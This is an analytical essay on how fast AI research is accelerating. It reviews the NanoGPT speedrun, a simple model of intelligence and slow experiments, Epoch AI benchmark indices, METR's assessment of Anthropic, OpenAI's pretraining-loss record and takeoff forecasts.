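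Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI already helps to improve AI, but he doesn't expect this to produce a fast take-off. He argues that friction in the research process takes away part of each gain as systems become more complicated, and that adding agents and chips leads to more repeated work. This is plausible for a large organisation, although AI may also be good at removing some of the friction, such as unreadable code and missing records of past experiments.

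### The NanoGPT speed record

Repeated work on a small program gives more direct evidence of diminishing returns. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as quickly as possible. Competitors have changed almost every part of the training program, including the optimizer, the attention layers and the precision of the numbers it uses.

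After 53 improvements, training was 23.5 times as fast as at the start. The first part of the competition made it about 15 times as fast, and later changes multiplied that by only about 1.6. The gains from AIDE²'s rewrites of its research agent levelled off similarly.

A total improvement of 23.5-fold is still large, equal to about three and a half years of progress at Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5-fold efficiency gains per year. If AI researchers at a leading company achieved that in a few months, AI would advance very rapidly, even if progress then slowed.

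It is hard to say whether they could. The original program was only about 300 lines long, and its author wrote it to be readable, not fast, so it had more easy improvements left than a leading company's training program would. On the other hand, the competition largely excludes better training data and methods that help only at large scale, and a small part of AI development should run out of improvements sooner than the whole. The record also doesn't include the hours of work behind the improvements, so it can't be used to estimate *r*, the returns to research, reliably.

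### Data and answers that are hard to check

The speedrun is ideal for AI because a computer can check every result in minutes. AI can practise without human examples in such fields, and Naam expects it to become far better than people at them. Robin Hanson doubts this would help much elsewhere. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (November 2026), he compares an AI industry that is good mostly at mathematics and code to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to sell mathematical advice to the world. Demand for the advice would be too low, and too little of the skill would carry over to other professions. He adds that physics simulations, which could make physical work easier to check, have brought only limited gains so far.

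Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, as arguing that AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in every field where it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel thinks AI research is one of these fields. He estimates that an automated researcher, working about ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

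Patel is right about research that resembles the speedrun, in which researchers can clearly measure the effect of each change. Deciding which approach a company should spend a year on is much harder to practise, because the company sees the result only once, at the end of the year. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, stresses this kind of skill in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Developing AI also involves judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, and running huge computing clusters. Much of the knowledge needed for this work exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done.

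Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks AI companies would need months of such recordings, their first attempt to use them would fail, and people would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Many small delays like these could add several years to a take-off. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI laboratories, describes a similar problem today. An environment that teaches models to resist attacks needs tasks written by experts in those attacks, and there are few such experts to hire. He says companies that hurry produce poor material.

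The reply is that AI needs so much data only because it learns inefficiently. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the experience that self-driving cars have needed. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a more human-like learning method fairly quickly. A system that learned this way could practise mostly in digital environments and then need only a small sample of real work from each new field. Davidson's argument depends on automated researchers finding fundamentally new methods, and Reed doubts they would be good at this.

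Better sample efficiency would remove much of this limit, but not all of it. Suppose an AI has to study 1,000 month-long projects to learn how to manage research, and 50 teams agree to record theirs. Collecting the data takes 20 months. If the AI needed only 10 projects, the teams could record them all in one month, but no faster, because more efficient learning doesn't shorten the projects themselves.

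Patel suspects that AI will need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field except those where its answers can be checked. This is compatible with his other opinion. AI research could speed up first, while AI improved more slowly at law, management and laboratory science until someone found a more efficient way for it to learn.

### Large advantages and short timescales

A 2026 paper uses a simple model to ask how much intelligence can help when progress depends on tests. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a researcher choosing from a pool of hypotheses, of which a share *q* would lead to progress. With probability β, the researcher picks the most productive one, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test leads to progress is

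β + (1 − β)*q*.

Intelligence raises β but doesn't make the test any shorter.

If half of all hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 has a 95 percent chance of picking a productive one, and an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 has a 55 percent chance. The superintelligent researcher is therefore only 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten hypotheses is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

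Luuk ran simulations in which the researchers already had most of the knowledge they needed. When none of the hypotheses in the pool were certain to be useless, the superintelligent researcher finished 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When three quarters were certain to be useless, it finished 7.5 times as fast. Its advantage grew because the ordinary researcher slowed from about 20 steps to nearly 100, while the superintelligent one went from 12 steps to 13.

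This creates a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast take-off through physical inventions. Intelligence gives little advantage if the remaining problems are easy, and if they are hard, it helps a lot but solving them takes many real-world tests. In Luuk's physical simulation, each test took 100 times as long as in the digital one. Even a researcher that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital simulation.

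Luuk accepts that a large advantage and a short timescale can occur together in digital work. Most AI research is digital, so the dilemma is weak evidence against a fast research loop. It is better evidence that a system that became superintelligent in a data centre would need longer to master biotechnology or manufacturing.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The ninefold ceiling comes from setting the ordinary researcher's β at 0.1, and nobody knows what value describes human scientists. At 0.01, the ceiling would be ninetyfold. The simulation also leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone and ways of combining earlier results. Automated laboratories could speed up research by running many tests at once. A hundred independent one-week tests would then take one week, but if each depended on the result of the last, they would take almost two years.

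People can also add delays on purpose. When Luuk required slow authorisation for some steps in the digital simulation, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent researcher wasted so little time otherwise that waiting for authorisation made up most of the time it took.

### Which limits affect which kind of progress

An agent's own learning, the research loop and the wider economy each depend on different things:

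| Limit | Agent's own learning | Research loop | Wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training experiments | Little effect | Strong | Indirect |
| Memory for what an agent learns | Strong | Weak | Indirect |
| Improvements getting harder to find | Moderate | Strong | Indirect |
| Results that are hard to check | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Slow physical tests | Strong in physical work | Weak, except for new hardware | Strong |
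| Regulation and slow adoption | Little effect | Little effect | Strong |

Memory matters most for inner adaptation. According to *What I've been thinking about this weekend* (2026), the language model Llama 3 70B uses about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context but less than a tenth of a bit of its weights for each token of training text, a difference of about 35 million times. At 320 kilobytes per token, the six months of work imagined earlier, or 125 million tokens, would fill about 40 terabytes. The research loop largely avoids this problem because it only has to save its code and results.

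Slow tests limit both an agent's learning and the economy, but for different reasons. A clinical trial gives an AI information it needs to design the next drug. The regulator's approval adds little to what the AI knows, but no one can sell the drug without it. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano calls such steps weak links. Even if AI invents many promising cancer drugs, they must still go through years of trials and approvals before they reach patients.

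Economic limits could hide a fast take-off in AI capabilities. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable expectation. At that rate, world output would take about 14 to 18 years to double. By Christiano's test, which requires output to double in four years or in one, there would be no take-off, however quickly AI was improving.

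## How fast is AI improving now, and how much of that is due to AI?

Economic output can lag far behind capability, so researchers who want to know how fast AI is improving measure the models themselves. In 2026, Epoch AI did this with public benchmarks, METR with Anthropic's internal records, and OpenAI with its own training runs. All three found that progress had recently sped up, but they disagree about when this happened and differ widely on how much of the speedup is due to AI.

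### What public benchmarks show

One benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. An index gets around this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how the organisation built one for mathematics. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is

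σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, and two raise it to 88 percent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. "Twice as fast" on this index means that the score rises by twice as many points per year. Nobody can say whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much ability as ten near the bottom.

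Epoch AI looked for acceleration in the ECI, the mathematics index, METR's measure of task length, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. To the early part of each record it fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a constant rate of progress to one that becomes infinite on a specific date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added the next result, and repeated the process. A curve that only fits the known data usually does badly on this test.

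All but WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML was the exception because developers hadn't trained models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools.

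This acceleration began in 2024. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, and to the increases in reinforcement learning and computation per answer that came at about the same time. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. The three measures that accelerated also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

Revenue is an alternative measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can mislead because total growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate, as the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold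 a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns 90 and triples every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public benchmarks also miss the models that companies use internally before releasing them. METR included these models in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. They also held about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

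The main result that METR could publish is based on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the trend includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

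Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

Weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also includes doubts about how good a measure the AECI is. The earlier period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so at least part of this acceleration is in addition to the one Epoch AI found.

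METR had thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a company would have to increase its other inputs enormously to double the pace.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself says allows several interpretations.

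Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, but METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez reports in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the threshold, based on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

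### What "80 percent of the acceleration" means

METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. This doesn't mean that AI does 80 percent of the research. Set the old pace at 1 and the new one at 2. The acceleration is the additional 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The result changes a lot across METR's range:

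| New pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's added contribution | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The old pace already included some help from AI coding tools, so these figures cover only what AI has added since.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, the most obvious explanation other than AI, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but steady growth was already part of the old pace, so only faster growth could explain faster progress. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

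In a July note on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) explained why such estimates are difficult. Researchers have to estimate how much progress came from human work and training computation before they can credit the rest to AI, so any error in those estimates changes AI's share. If other causes contributed 0.4 of the acceleration in the example instead of 0.2, AI's share would be 60 percent.

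There is also some direct evidence for AI's role. The AECI began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. According to Anthropic, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, though people still supervised it. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

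The timing alone is weak evidence, since several things changed in late 2025. The public evidence that AI is a major cause is much stronger than the public evidence for the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

The estimate suggests that Anthropic may have reached the bottom of the range that Davidson and Houlden forecast for fully automated research, an initial 2- to 32-fold speed-up in software progress, while people still direct the research. If total progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and computing power still contributes 0.5, software must now contribute 1.5, up from 0.5. Without AI, software would contribute only 0.7, so AI would account for a speed-up of about 2.1-fold in software progress.

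### Objections to the doubling

Toby Ord reads the AECI differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Ord calculates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before if one allows for this jump. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is roughly half a year of progress at the old rate, which is a plausible size for such a jump.

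Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. They were the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and the unpublished evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer if METR judged the unpublished evidence well, but outsiders can't check that. METR also repeated its published analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave about the same result.

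Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with its rivals' progress than with its own past progress. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. Its growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. Karthik Tadepalli, who modelled the research loop, tried to use public data to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced that the result was right.

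The choice of tasks could bias the figure in either direction. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ECI suggests, so an index with more software tasks would give them higher scores. On the other hand, METR notes that scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though models now solve famous open problems. An index can miss an important advance when its hardest questions are much easier than the work that models have started to do.

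### Why staff estimates are weaker evidence

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because an increase in one person's productivity isn't the same as an increase in the company's speed.

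By the formula from the example of a ten-week research project, if 45 percent of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes 12 times as fast, the whole goes twice as fast. If the rest goes only 6 times as fast, the whole still goes 1.8 times as fast. So a doubling in what employees report may correspond to a very small change in the company's pace.

Greenblatt (2026) uses similar steps in *My picture of the present in AI* to estimate that AI made engineering at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. For example, suppose faster engineering raises total research labour by 40 percent, but work on algorithms speeds up by only 25 percent because experiments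 still need chips. If better algorithms supply 70 percent of progress, AI improves about 18 percent faster.

People may also misjudge their own gains. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who makes ten graphs in the time one used to take isn't ten times as useful if only the first graph mattered. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. In a review of an Anthropic risk report the same month, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

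A randomised trial should avoid this problem. METR had developers list programming tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down. Newer tools speed them up, but in its February 2026 progress report, METR called the method unreliable because some developers now refuse to take part or leave out the tasks AI helps with most. One participant told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

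Such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Across all twelve tasks, AI makes the developer 3.2 times as fast. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.3 times.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in their productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the minimum gain from this figure. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about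 the code is also doubtful, because AI can write code that a person wouldn't have bothered to write.

Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for this claim. Anthropic would have to be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely. Probably few survey respondents have this comparison in mind, which is another reason their answers vary so much.

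### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on tasks or on opinions. Pretraining loss is how badly a base model, one that has had no training beyond pretraining, predicts unseen text. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over many pieces. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports results on OpenAI's internal code, which the models hadn't seen. The middle column below converts each loss into a typical probability of the right continuation, assuming natural logarithms:

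| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

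The differences in loss look small but add up over a long text. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the model assigns about 3 million times as much probability to an actual passage of 100 pieces.

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computation and data, would suggest a slowdown.

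The sevenfold figure is so high partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all the progress must have come from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Loss did not capture that progress, and it could equally exaggerate progress in a later period when pretraining improved faster than everything else.

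A change in how OpenAI divides text into pieces may have made the early period look slower than it was. If the new method produces 10 percent fewer pieces, a model that predicts the same text equally well has an 11 percent higher loss per piece. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again. Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test data are limited. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the acceleration but can't rule it out.

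Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but less than a third if it were 0.4. Near the minimum, a tiny improvement in loss could correspond to a large gain in ability.

OpenAI gives AI much less credit than METR does. It attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks AI's share could rise abruptly. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems one after another once they reached a loss of about 0.76, and he considers it conceivable that pretraining advances will start to come in the same way as soon as 2027. He admits that machine learning relies more on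 experiments than mathematics does, but points out that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which uses the company's own figures to show that models with nearly equal loss can have very different AECI scores. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. His comparison and OpenAI's flat years both suggest that loss is a good measure of pretraining progress but a poor measure of the finished system's capabilities.

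### Gains that these measures would miss

None of these measures would reliably detect progress from inner adaptation. Pretraining loss reflects some in-context learning, but not what an agent remembers from one job to the next.

An agent that learned faster within a task would finish more tasks and so score higher on benchmark indexes. If learning speed is doubling every three months, as EdgeBench suggests, that might raise the AECI. But an ordinary benchmark starts the agent fresh on every task, so better retention from one task to the next would hardly affect its score.

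Suppose a company's agents spent three months working on its training code and kept excellent notes. They might become much more useful to its researchers while the underlying model's loss and benchmark scores stayed the same. The improvement would appear first in staff surveys and the amount of code produced. It could raise the AECI later if the agents helped build a better next model. METR's method would then correctly attribute some of the acceleration to AI, but it couldn't separate the contribution of the agents' notes from that of the model's weights. Giving the same research tasks to copies of the agents with and without the notes would separate the two.

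### Will the acceleration continue?

The doubling could be a one-time increase, caused by AI becoming a good coding assistant, or an early part of a continuing rise. METR found signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. It saw no major limit from algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

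The two possibilities will be hard to tell apart for a while. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, the company would make two years' worth of old progress in the next year. If the pace rose steadily from two to four times the old rate, it would make about 2.9 years' worth. METR's interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even after another year the data might not show which is happening. The difference would be much clearer in the year after that, with 2 years' worth of progress in the first case and 5.8 in the second.

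### Forecasts of the take-off period

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has AI research doubling in speed in early 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. If METR is right, Anthropic reached that doubling a few months earlier than in the scenario. This is some evidence for the scenario, but its later steps depend on AI doing research with much less human help than it needs now.

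*Agreements Have a Clock* builds a model from the group's estimate that a full-speed take-off would take 18 months. In the model, AI makes research ten times as productive at the end as at the start, with the same computing power. The first half of the progress on the model's capability scale takes about 15 months, and the second half about 3. The paper also models a 36-month take-off. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they show how someone could watch most of a take-off and still have little time left.

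Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies build it within the next year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

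Expert panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events.

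Different definitions explain part of the gap. An AI could automate its own research and still be worse than a good therapist or negotiator, and because the panel's milestone covers "every" occupation, one that is hard to automate can delay it for years. But a system that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would meet that milestone too, so someone who expects such a system by 2028 disagrees with the panels about whether progress in AI research would spread quickly to everything else. The panels also answered in April and May, before METR had examined Anthropic and before some of the year's largest advances.

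### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have recently been too cautious more often than too bold. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. An earlier Redwood Research post predicted that AI would make research engineering inside leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. Anthropic seems to have doubled its overall rate of progress before then, which would require a considerably larger speed-up in engineering.

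In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most and predicted a score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

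This record is a limited reason to give the panels' dates less weight. A forecaster who underestimated mathematics scores and company revenue over 18 months could still be right about how long AI will take to master every profession. The best-tested predictions are also about the kinds of work on which AI has improved fastest.

Expectations about the pace of AI progress have changed too. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold increase in that pace, which METR considered unprecedented and a possible sign of transformative effects on research. Fifteen months later, METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic was already improving its models that fast on well-specified tasks.
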